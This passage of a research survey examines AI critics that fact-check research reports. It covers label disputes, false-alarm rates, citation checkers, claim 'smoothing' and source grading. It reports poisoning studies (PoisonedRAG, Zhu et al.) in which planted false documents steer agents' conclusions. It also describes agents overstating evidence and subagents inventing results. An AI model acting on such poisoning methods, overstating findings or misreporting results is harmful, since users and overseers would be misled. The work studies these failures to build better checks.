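Huang and colleagues then let critics dispute the experts' labels by submitting their own verdicts with evidence. The expert compares this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the critic's case is stronger. Critics receive a score only after this review, based on the revised labels.

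The experts went through three such rounds, each with a stronger critic, without being told how good the critics were. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

In the first round, the critic was right and the expert wrong on 40 hidden claims, and the experts corrected 32 of them. On 23 others, the expert was right and the critic wrong, and the experts kept the right answer for 19. The experts ended up more accurate than they or the critic had been alone (the critic's accuracy was about 73%). But both were wrong on 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of them. A critic challenges a label only when it disagrees with it, so mistakes they share remain until a better critic checks the labels.

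The experts also saw the same claims repeatedly, and no comparison group rechecked its answers without a critic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rechecking alone.

Older benchmarks have similar problems with their labels. DeepFact's critic disagreed with 90 of 200 labels from ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. When other experts reviewed 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the critic on 28. One claim in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. It is labeled as supported, but the evidence covers only common variants of the gene, and a rare variant is known to raise the risk. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used models to pick out suspicious cases for people to review, and also found wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks.

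After reviewing the SciFact labels that the critic disputed, Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of its accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The new estimate is probably too high, because they didn't review the labels the critic agreed with, and correcting any wrong ones among those would lower its score.

People are much more consistent when the evidence is in front of them. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether short quotations supported clinical claims and gave the same verdict on 91.4% of 70 pairs. A model agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%. The experts in *DeepFact* had to find the evidence themselves, which probably explains much of their difficulty. Annotators can still be less consistent when they have to sort errors into types, as they did for Hirsch and colleagues.

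### How DeepFact's critic works

The critic, DeepFact-Eval, has to find its own evidence too. Applied to the claim that the CMA closed its Amazon case in February 2024, it would work like this:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the claim means, for instance which of several Amazon cases the sentence is about.
2. It writes up to five search queries intended to cover different kinds of relevant documents.
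3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a smaller model summarises them.
4. It writes detailed questions about each document to recover what the summary left out, such as the exact date of closure.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can search once more. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons.

The detailed questions resemble those of DeepVerifier, which Wan and colleagues designed to check short answers.

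Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with earlier checkers on 621 claims. Two of these, SAFE and FIRE, search the web for each fact in a sentence and judge it from short snippets of the results. The team also repurposed GPT-Researcher, a research agent, as a critic. The figures for unsupported claims caught are estimates based on the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Critic | Model | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
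|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | about 80% | 59.4% |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | about 59% | 41.7% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | about 22% | 1.1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 77% | 11.8% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8.1% |

About 61% of the claims were supported, so a critic that accepted everything would have been more accurate than SAFE or FIRE. Both often rejected a sound claim because no snippet confirmed it. They also judged each sentence in pieces and rejected the whole sentence if one piece failed. GPT-Researcher instead accepted most of the unsupported claims, often just because a source was on the same subject.

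DeepFact-Eval was clearly better than the others, but the comparison favours it. The experts had revised the labels partly in response to its challenges, so any of its mistakes that they accepted count as correct answers.

### When most claims are sound

Even a good critic can raise many false alarms, because most claims in a decent report are sound. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A critic catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, which is close to DeepFact-Eval's performance. It flags 16 unsupported claims and 8 sound ones, so a third of its 24 flags are false alarms. It also misses 4 unsupported claims.

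Now suppose a better writer leaves only 5 unsupported claims. The same critic behaves like this:

| | 20 unsupported | 5 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Sound claims flagged | 8 | 9.5 on average |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 30% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 4 | 1 |

If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the critic catches, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, then

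share of flags that are right = uc / (uc + (1 − u)f).

When 5 claims are unsupported, a critic that caught all of them would raise the share of its flagged claims that are actually unsupported only from 30% to 34%. Flagging half as many sound claims would raise it to 46%. As writers improve, it therefore becomes more important for a critic to avoid flagging sound claims.

False alarms also distort measurements. This critic would flag 24% of the claims in the first report as unsupported and 13.5% in the second, when the true figures are 20% and 5%. The better writer's rate of unsupported claims is a quarter of the other's, but it would appear to be more than half.

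### Checking whether references exist

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, provide a real example. Their system checks whether a reference in a scientific paper exists and has the right details, without asking whether it supports the text. The work is divided among five agents:

- An extractor reads the paper and splits each reference into its title, authors, venue and other details.
- A memory agent looks for the reference among those the system has already verified.
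- A web search agent retrieves pages about any reference not found there.
- A scholar agent consults scholarly databases and publishers' records if the web pages do not settle the matter.
- A judge compares the reference with what the two search agents found.

If the judge still finds no match, the system calls the reference fake.

The researchers tested it on two sets of references. The generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which they made by altering the titles, authors or other details of real ones. The real-world set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual papers. Fake or faulty references make up 41% of the generated set and 14% of the real-world set.

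| System | Test set | Fakes caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Generated | 97.1% | 3.8% | 94.7% |
| | Real-world | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Generated | 75.2% | 14.2% | 78.6% |
| | Real-world | 75.2% | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Generated | 91.4% | 0% | 100% |
| | Real-world | 78.4% | 47.7% | 21.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro performed almost identically on both sets, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 79% to 46% because fakes were rarer in the real-world set. Most of CiteAudit's decline has the same cause. On the real-world set, CiteAudit missed only 23 fakes but flagged 149 correct references.

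GPT-5.2, by contrast, flagged none of the real references in the generated set but nearly half of those from actual papers. Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is realistic because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72.4% of the fakes in both sets. That comparison leaves out the real references, where GPT-5.2's results changed most. The generated set took its references from bibliographic records, which are cleaner than the references in actual papers.

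Fake references are probably much rarer still in most conference papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) calculated in *HALLMARK* that if 2% of references were fake, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right. That was the best result among critics developed independently of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught far more fakes (92%, compared with Gemini's 48%), but only about 10% of its flags would be right.

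The models caught more fakes when they could search bibliographic databases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled. Claude tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although no database covers every paper. Access to sources therefore helps only if the critic does not treat a failed search as proof that the reference is fake. Critics also need to agree on what a fake is, because their ranking in *HALLMARK* depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as one.

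### Claims that are hard to judge

Critics do best when someone hands them the right passage. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six models judge 1,738 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading information in Japan. They measured performance with an F1 score averaged over the three possible verdicts, where 1 is perfect:

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-Swallow | GPT-5.1 |
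|---|---|---|
| The relevant passage | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| A long extract from the page | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The smaller model's accuracy fell much more than the larger model's when they had to find the evidence themselves. A test that supplies the right passage can therefore make two critics seem closer in accuracy than they would be in practice.

A claim that must be checked against several passages is harder still, because a critic may confirm one part and overlook another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, and sometimes added requirements of their own. DeepFact-Eval made the first mistake when checking a sentence that said a research agent was tested on "multi-hop" question sets, whose questions require combining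 several facts. It confirmed that the agent's developers had used the named sets but missed that one of them, Natural Questions, is not multi-hop.

Some sentences make sense only with context from elsewhere in the report, but that context can mislead a critic. When Niwa and colleagues showed models the question and full answer along with each claim, LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, went from calling 54% of claims supported to calling 93% supported. It had the relevant passage both times, as well as instructions to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. With smaller models, it may be safer to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone and hide the rest of the report from the critic.

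All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. Claude Sonnet 5 was 67% accurate on the direct answers and 77% accurate on the details. A critic's average score can therefore overstate its accuracy on the claims readers care about most.

Numbers are difficult to check because a value can appear in the source but refer to something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the value in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. Tables on web pages can cause the same error, so a critic has to match the row, column, unit and year as well as the number. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark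 for research reports, tells its critic not to rely only on tables from PDFs for exact arithmetic unless their contents have been verified.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number match its source. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and people could trace most of the rest to a proper source, so a claim it fails to certify is more likely to be sound than not.

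Critics also miss small errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that a critic had accepted and found five wrong, though none was invented. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another presented a weaker recommendation as the strongest class. Accepted claims that a second critic disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a random sample, so disagreement between critics can help a person choose which claims to check.

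When judges disagree about whether a claim is overstated, it is often unclear who is right. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Differences in strictness can change results greatly. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two critics checked the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One found 28.8% unsupported and the other 11.0%.

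Finally, a critic may be unable to open the cited page, for instance because of a paywall. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation as failed if the critic was unsure, and CiteAudit calls a reference fake if it finds no match. But *CompareDR* has a separate verdict for insufficient material, and *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) adds a category for references that its critic can neither confirm nor reject. *HalluHard* (2026) marks technical failures separately and calculates its hallucination rate only from claims that its critic could verify. Leaving out the other claims is fairer to the writer, but a report that cites mostly inaccessible pages could get a good score based on very few claims, so the score needs to be reported with the share of claims that the critic was able to check.

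## Whether support from the cited source is enough

A critic could judge every claim correctly against its cited page and still approve misleading sentences. Suppose the report on Amazon cited a trade blog that wrongly dates the end of the CMA's case to February 2024. A sentence repeating that date would pass an entailment test. Likewise, a news story from before the closure would support the statement that the CMA is still investigating. A sentence can also pass when its own source supports it but two other pages cited in the same report contradict it.

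Ding and colleagues describe a chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. A source registry helps with the citation and an entailment test helps with the passage, but neither checks whether the source is reliable. An accurate citation can lead to a passage that somebody planted. Ding and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, a 2024 study in which adding a handful of crafted passages to a document collection changed a system's answers about 90% of the time. They also warn of confident syntheses that combine several papers into a claim none of them makes.

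### Smoothing

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often that happens. They call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

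One of their examples comes from a report by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on two ways of building models that handle both text and images. One way converts images into discrete tokens, which the model predicts one after another like words. The other uses diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it into an image. According to the report, image tokens appear "more promising than a Stable-Diffusion-centered architecture". Some of its cited papers support this, but in others, diffusion or a mixture of the two methods scales better and needs less computing power.

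An ordinary entailment test can miss this because it sees only the passages someone gives it. If P is the favourable passages, D is everything in the cited documents and s is the conclusion, the clearest cases of smoothing have

φ(P, s) = 1 but φ(D, s) = 0.

Additional evidence can undo a conclusion, even though additional premises never do in formal logic. A critic therefore has to look for the passages that the writer left out.

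The scoring system, SmoothScore, does this in five steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, along with any hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, a support agent and a skeptic agent search the full text of every document the report cites. In a paper on the token-based model Emu3, the support agent found that Emu3 beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, when people rated the images. The skeptic found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test.
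3. A model identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as performance, or how well each method fits the way developers train language models.
4. A model sorts the evidence by aspect, whichever side it favours, so the two Emu3 results end up next to each other.
5. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

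| Score | Smallest repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or degree of confidence, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The conclusion about image tokens scored 4. The judge accepted that tokens are workable and improving rapidly, but found that the evidence did not show they were more promising overall.

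The system is designed not to penalize carefully worded claims. The skeptic labels evidence for a limitation that the claim already states, and the judge does not count exceptions against a claim if its wording allows them. For example, one failure would refute "always works" but not "can work".

*ConflictScore* (2026) describes a related measure that compares each small claim with each document separately. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that every document could support a claim in such a test even if the claim leaves out an important condition. Separate comparisons also take more computation, because their number is the number of claims times the number of documents. Showing a model all the documents at once is faster, but *ConflictScore* reports that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

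### How often agents smooth

Singha Roy and colleagues scored over 5,600 conclusions that seven systems reached on 125 questions from four benchmarks. The four OpenAI and Anthropic models used ordinary web search, while Gemini Deep Research, DR Tulu and QUEST are dedicated research agents. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more, meaning they needed more than an added caveat. The last column combines the four benchmarks.

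| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 23% | 23% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 45% | 52% | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 46% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| QUEST | 55% | 64% | 68% | 73% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 68% | 59% | 62% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 90% | 85% | 92% | 33% |

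Even the two best systems overstated about a quarter of their conclusions, and Gemini overstated about nine in ten. A third of Gemini's conclusions had to be substantially narrowed or replaced, compared with 2% of Sol's. DR Tulu's result is notable because its developers had rewarded it for supported citations. That reward does not test whether a conclusion reflects all the cited evidence.

The reports repeatedly overstated their evidence by joining separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested, dropping the conditions under which a result held, or using words such as "ensures" and "definitively proves". For example, according to a Gemini report, combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser maps "ensures" that a fake satellite signal cannot mislead a self-driving car. The report's sources showed that the combination often detects such attacks but sometimes fails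 or reacts late. Overstatement was also more pronounced when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, which invites the agent to choose one.

Gemini's score may partly reflect how many documents it cites, but this does not seem to be the main cause. On ResearcherBench it cited an average of 39 documents per report, compared with about nine for Luna, which gave the skeptic far more material in which to find objections. Systems that cited more documents also tended to smooth more. But among reports by the same system, the number of documents cited had almost no correlation with smoothing (a rank correlation of 0.03).

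The score covers only documents the report cites. An agent that found a contradictory paper and left it out could therefore score better than one that cited the paper and played it down. The sample is also narrow, since 90 of the 125 questions are about AI or computer science.

### How far to trust the score

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the conclusions themselves without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5's scores matched the first researcher's almost as often, with the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

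Agreement was weaker on the question that matters most in the table. Of the conclusions to which GPT-5 gave a 3 or more, the first annotator gave only 62% a 3 or more. The average scores for the three systems in this sample also show that GPT-5 saw a larger gap between the systems than the annotator did:

| Scorer | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
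| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four scorers rank the systems in the same order, so GPT-5 is probably not just favouring another OpenAI model. But GPT-5 scores Luna and Gemini 1.33 points apart, while the annotator scores them only 0.75 apart. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages, and a person would probably call fewer than nine in ten of Gemini's conclusions materially overstated.

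### Agents that do not open what they cite

Agents are unlikely to mention a limitation they have never seen, and many cite pages without opening them. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and 45 of its 65 reports cited only pages it had not opened. It worked mainly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages, Sol 28%, Sonnet 5 about 2%, Opus 5.5 about 1% and DR Tulu 0.5%. Gemini's interface doesn't show which pages the agent opened.

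These figures do not explain the differences between systems. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the Claude models may have read more than the count shows. QUEST opened by far the most pages but smoothed much more than Luna. When QUEST visits a page, another model reads it and returns only what is relevant to the agent's stated goal, which could easily leave out a counterexample.

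A better test is to give the same model more to read. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the questions, using the full text of the documents the models had originally cited. In some versions, the researchers also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, mention disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the evidence clearly warranted it. The table gives the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

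| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

Documents and instructions together removed more than half of the overstated conclusions, and neither came close alone. The instructions describe much of what the judge penalises, so some of the improvement may just be more cautious wording. Wording can't fully explain Luna's improvement, though, because the instructions barely helped until it had the documents. The revised reports often kept the same main conclusion and added its limits. One still recommended combining several safeguards for training medical models on data from different hospitals, but added that the sources did not show these would remove every technical and legal barrier.

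Writing from full papers can also be harder than writing from abstracts. Ding and colleagues cite OARelatedWork, a 2024 test in which models grounded their statements correctly 92.9% of the time working from abstracts and 83.8% of the time working from full papers.

### Whether models can grade a source

An agent that reads everything it cites can still rely on poor sources, so some researchers have tested whether models can recognise them. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen-Plus to grade 3,996 sources returned by twelve AI models and search tools. Qwen-Plus scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the reputation of the site.

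On 45 pages that two students had also graded, the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.56 points on seven of the measures. The difference was largest for freshness, at 0.91 points. This matters because freshness had almost no correlation with any other measure, so a page on a reputable site may still be outdated. The researchers had used these same 45 pages to choose the examples in the model's prompt, so the model may do worse on new pages.

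GPT-5's sources had the highest overall score, 89 out of 100. Sources from Tavily, the search tool that also supplies the search summaries in AI-Q, had the lowest, 78. A tool from GenseeAI came third, but one of the researchers works for that company.

Models can judge a site's standing fairly well from its name. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open models to rank websites and compared the results with PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site. The best ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank. Adding text from the site usually made the rankings worse, perhaps because polished writing distracted the models. In a separate test with 120 yes-or-no questions, answers became more accurate when the system kept only the sources a model rated most authoritative. This supports grading sources, although PageRank measures prominence, and prominent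 sites can be wrong.

Models do worse when they have to pick out the weak sources from a set of search results. In *RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of less credible pages only 35% of the time, and the best model managed 40%. Most models were often partly right, and GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 84%. The models tended to accept pages that looked informative even if their origin was doubtful. The published percentages imply that the test had only about 20 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

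Sources of middling quality may be the hardest to grade. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on an artificial internet, excludes them from its main experiments because models in early trials struggled to distinguish them from good and bad sources. A research agent has to deal with them, since much of the real web is neither clearly reliable nor clearly unreliable.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

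Models often fail to apply their judgment of a source when they combine it with others. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same figure. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of people studied. They measured that source's influence as

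influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the suspect source's figure and c is the average of the other sources that took a position. A value of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 that it followed the suspect source.

In one case, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49%, with a margin of error of only 0.03 points, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the precision was suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, which is 80% to 90% of the way from the other sources' figure to the analyst's. When models reviewed an impossible margin like this on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time, but some of the other impossible statistics were much harder for them to spot.

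Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to perform. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because several models also gave less weight to sources with valid statistics. But some models did become more selective, judging by their figures. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while that of valid statistics fell from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid statistics from 0.58 to 0.54. However, a real critic would not know in advance which checks to run.

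Research agents have the same weakness. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and kept only those that five models with web search all identified as misleading. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. No report reached the false conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was added, and adding more made little difference.

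When the false documents arrived before the research began, agents adopted their conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Research done after the documents arrive apparently gives an agent some chance to find contrary evidence. Documents that looked like scientific papers misled the agents 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

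Zhu and colleagues also had an agent check DeerFlow's finished reports claim by claim. This lowered the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checker searched the same collection as the writer, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. An entailment test would do no better, because the false document does support the claim.

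Repetition can also give a weak source too much influence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models' answers generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse that pattern. An agent would make the same mistake if it counted ten web articles copied from one press release as ten confirmations. A critic therefore has to trace second-hand reports to their origin.

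### Fidelity or truth

Because models handle bad sources poorly, there is a case for having critics judge only whether a report is faithful to its sources and leaving readers to decide what is true. Hirsch and colleagues take this approach by assuming that an agent's inputs are true, and the SmoothScore judge must treat the evidence it receives as the only evidence. Anyone with the same documents can check the critic's verdict. The critic also has no reason to reject an accurately reported claim for conflicting with what its model learned in training.

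Grading sources, by contrast, requires a standard that people may not agree on. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news outlets, uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check but acknowledges that they are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A critic that relied on such ratings could discard accurate local reporting because the outlet is small or unknown. Checking directly whether a claim is true means searching beyond the cited source, as DeepFact's critic does. This takes more work, and the new sources may also be wrong.

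Many readers will not investigate whether a claim is true if that job is left to them. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that citations increase trust even when readers do not check them carefully. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that people use shortcuts when evaluating a source takes effort. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) points out that readers of an AI summary also see only a few sources, which makes the quality of each one more important.

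A report that hides a disagreement between its sources makes the reader's task even harder. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) reviews research showing that people start to ask who made a claim when it clashes with something they believe, so hiding the disagreement removes one reason to ask. Even a critic that judges only fidelity should therefore compare each conclusion with all the documents the report cites. It should check that the report mentions any disagreement, but it doesn't need to decide which source is right.

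A checker can then judge whether a source is reliable separately from whether it supports the claim. Microsoft's Critique and the skeptics in /deep-research judge the two together, so they may reject a claim only because its source is poor. With separate verdicts, readers of a report could see that a blog supports the February date but is a weak source for it, and they could look for the CMA's own page.

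A short description of the source would tell readers more than a grade. *MEDIAREF* (2026) tests models that write background checks on news outlets. Two experts found the checks generally clear and relevant, but some were too vague to verify, such as one that called an outlet right-leaning without specifying which right-leaning views it favoured. More specific checks tended to be easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two ratings.

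## What is done with a flagged claim, and what checking costs

After a critic flags a claim as unsupported, the system can delete the citation, delete or weaken the claim, search again, or show the claim to the reader as unverified.

Two measures help to compare these responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, define them as

faithfulness = (supported claims) / (claims with a citation),

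groundedness = (supported claims) / (all claims).

Suppose a report makes ten claims, each with a citation, and the only unsupported one is that the CMA closed its Amazon case in February 2024. Both measures start at 90%.

| Response | What the reader sees | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the citation | The February date, without a source | 100% | 90% |
| Delete the claim | Nothing about the closure | 100% | 100% |
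| Weaken the claim | The CMA closed the case, citing its case page | 100% | 100% |
| Search again | The CMA closed the case on 3 November, citing its case page | 100% | 100% |
| Show it as unverified | The February date, with a warning | 90% | 90% |

Deleting only the citation gives a perfect score for faithfulness but leaves the wrong date in the report. It also removes the link that would have let a reader discover the mistake. If the next sentence has a citation, the reader may assume that it covers the date too. AI-Q's code deletes only the citation when a cited address is missing from its log. Groundedness exposes the problem because it also counts uncited claims. But neither measure shows what a reader loses through a deletion, since three of the responses score 100% on both and only one of those three gives the right date.

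The best response depends on what the critic found. If the cited page contradicts the claim, as here, the system can use that page to correct the claim. If the page doesn't mention the claim, another search may find a source that does, provided the agent can change the sentence to fit the new source. An agent that has to keep the sentence may settle for any page on the same subject. If the claim is overstated, the agent should weaken it by removing the unsupported part. Writing that the CMA "reportedly" closed the case in February would make the date sound less certain but leave it wrong. If none of this works, deleting the claim is safest, but some flags are false alarms, so deletion also removes some sound claims.

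### Unverified is different from refuted

/deep-research labels a claim "unverified" if its skeptics could not check it, for instance because of a rate limit or an error connecting to the model. Anthropic specifies that such a claim does not count as refuted. A technical failure is not evidence of when the CMA closed its case. If failures counted as refutations, an outage would remove true claims, and a reader could easily think the skeptics had found evidence against them.

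Ignoring the missing votes could be worse. SkillsMP's *deep-research*, another developer's recreation of the script, keeps a claim if fewer than two of its three skeptics refute it. Taken literally, that rule would confirm a claim whose skeptics had all crashed, because none of them refuted it. A third category, for claims neither confirmed nor refuted, avoids both mistakes.

The label covers only some of the claims that remain in doubt. A skeptic that finishes its check but is still uncertain must vote to refute, so the report omits claims the skeptics checked but could not settle, along with the false ones.

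Checks by ordinary code need the same category. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that people could trace most of the numbers their program failed to certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). Deleting them all would have removed more sound numbers than unsound ones. They recommend passing these numbers to a person. A language model with the same evidence recognised more of the sound numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

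### What revision does to the rest of the report

Correcting a report can damage parts that nobody criticised. Chen and colleagues asked five research agents to revise their reports after one of three kinds of feedback: a request to add a missing point, a request to change the format, or only an instruction to reflect and revise. The agents added the missing point 90% to 94% of the time. But averaged over the three kinds of feedback, 16% to 28% of the points a report had already covered were missing or less complete in the new version.

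Citations usually got worse too. When OpenAI's agent was asked for one missing point, its faithfulness fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. Perplexity's agent fell by 56 to 67 points when it was told only to reflect and revise. Under the same instruction, DR Tulu, which its developers had rewarded for supported citations, lost fewer than 6 points. More detailed prompts and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem.

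The requests concerned missing content and format, so correcting an unsupported sentence may do less damage. These agents are also fairly old. Still, it seems sensible to let an agent change only the flagged sentence and use code to keep the rest unchanged.

### Answering an objection with a caveat

Some objections call for new research, and an agent may respond to them by editing the text. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in two case studies. Each used the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables doesn't match its assumptions. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money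 for computing to answer each question and write a paper. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results.

The agents also received reviews as they worked, from three outside reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that an agent had chosen its examples by hand.

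The agents responded to fundamental objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. When the second agent's early detectors failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It revised the paper through ten rounds of review without returning to the design, and every round ended in a "Weak Reject". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool.

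The human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One expert called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent's own reviewer had criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Each caveat may have made the paper more honest, but together they made the agent's findings hard to see.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, so they could not simply report that an approach had failed. The reviewing subagent never saw a good paper, so it may have been inclined to reject everything. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses, but it covered only one of the two questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that this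 could have influenced the design.

Adding a caveat is often enough to fix a flagged claim in a cited report. If a page gives a figure for Britain and the report applies it to Europe, the agent can narrow the claim to Britain. But if a critic objects that a conclusion about regulators rests on two convenient cases, adding "in some cases" makes the sentence defensible without answering the user's question. The agent could look for more cases instead.

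The agents did better with false statements. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs where a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft.

### Letting the research agent decide

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that introduces criticism earlier. A research agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol writes about fifteen possible research questions and sends its five favourites, without their ranking, to a critic running on GPT-6 Astra. The agent then decides which of the critic's points to adopt and records its reasons. After the agent has done the research and written a draft, a reviewer running on Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the analysis from the stored records, and the agent has two hours to respond.

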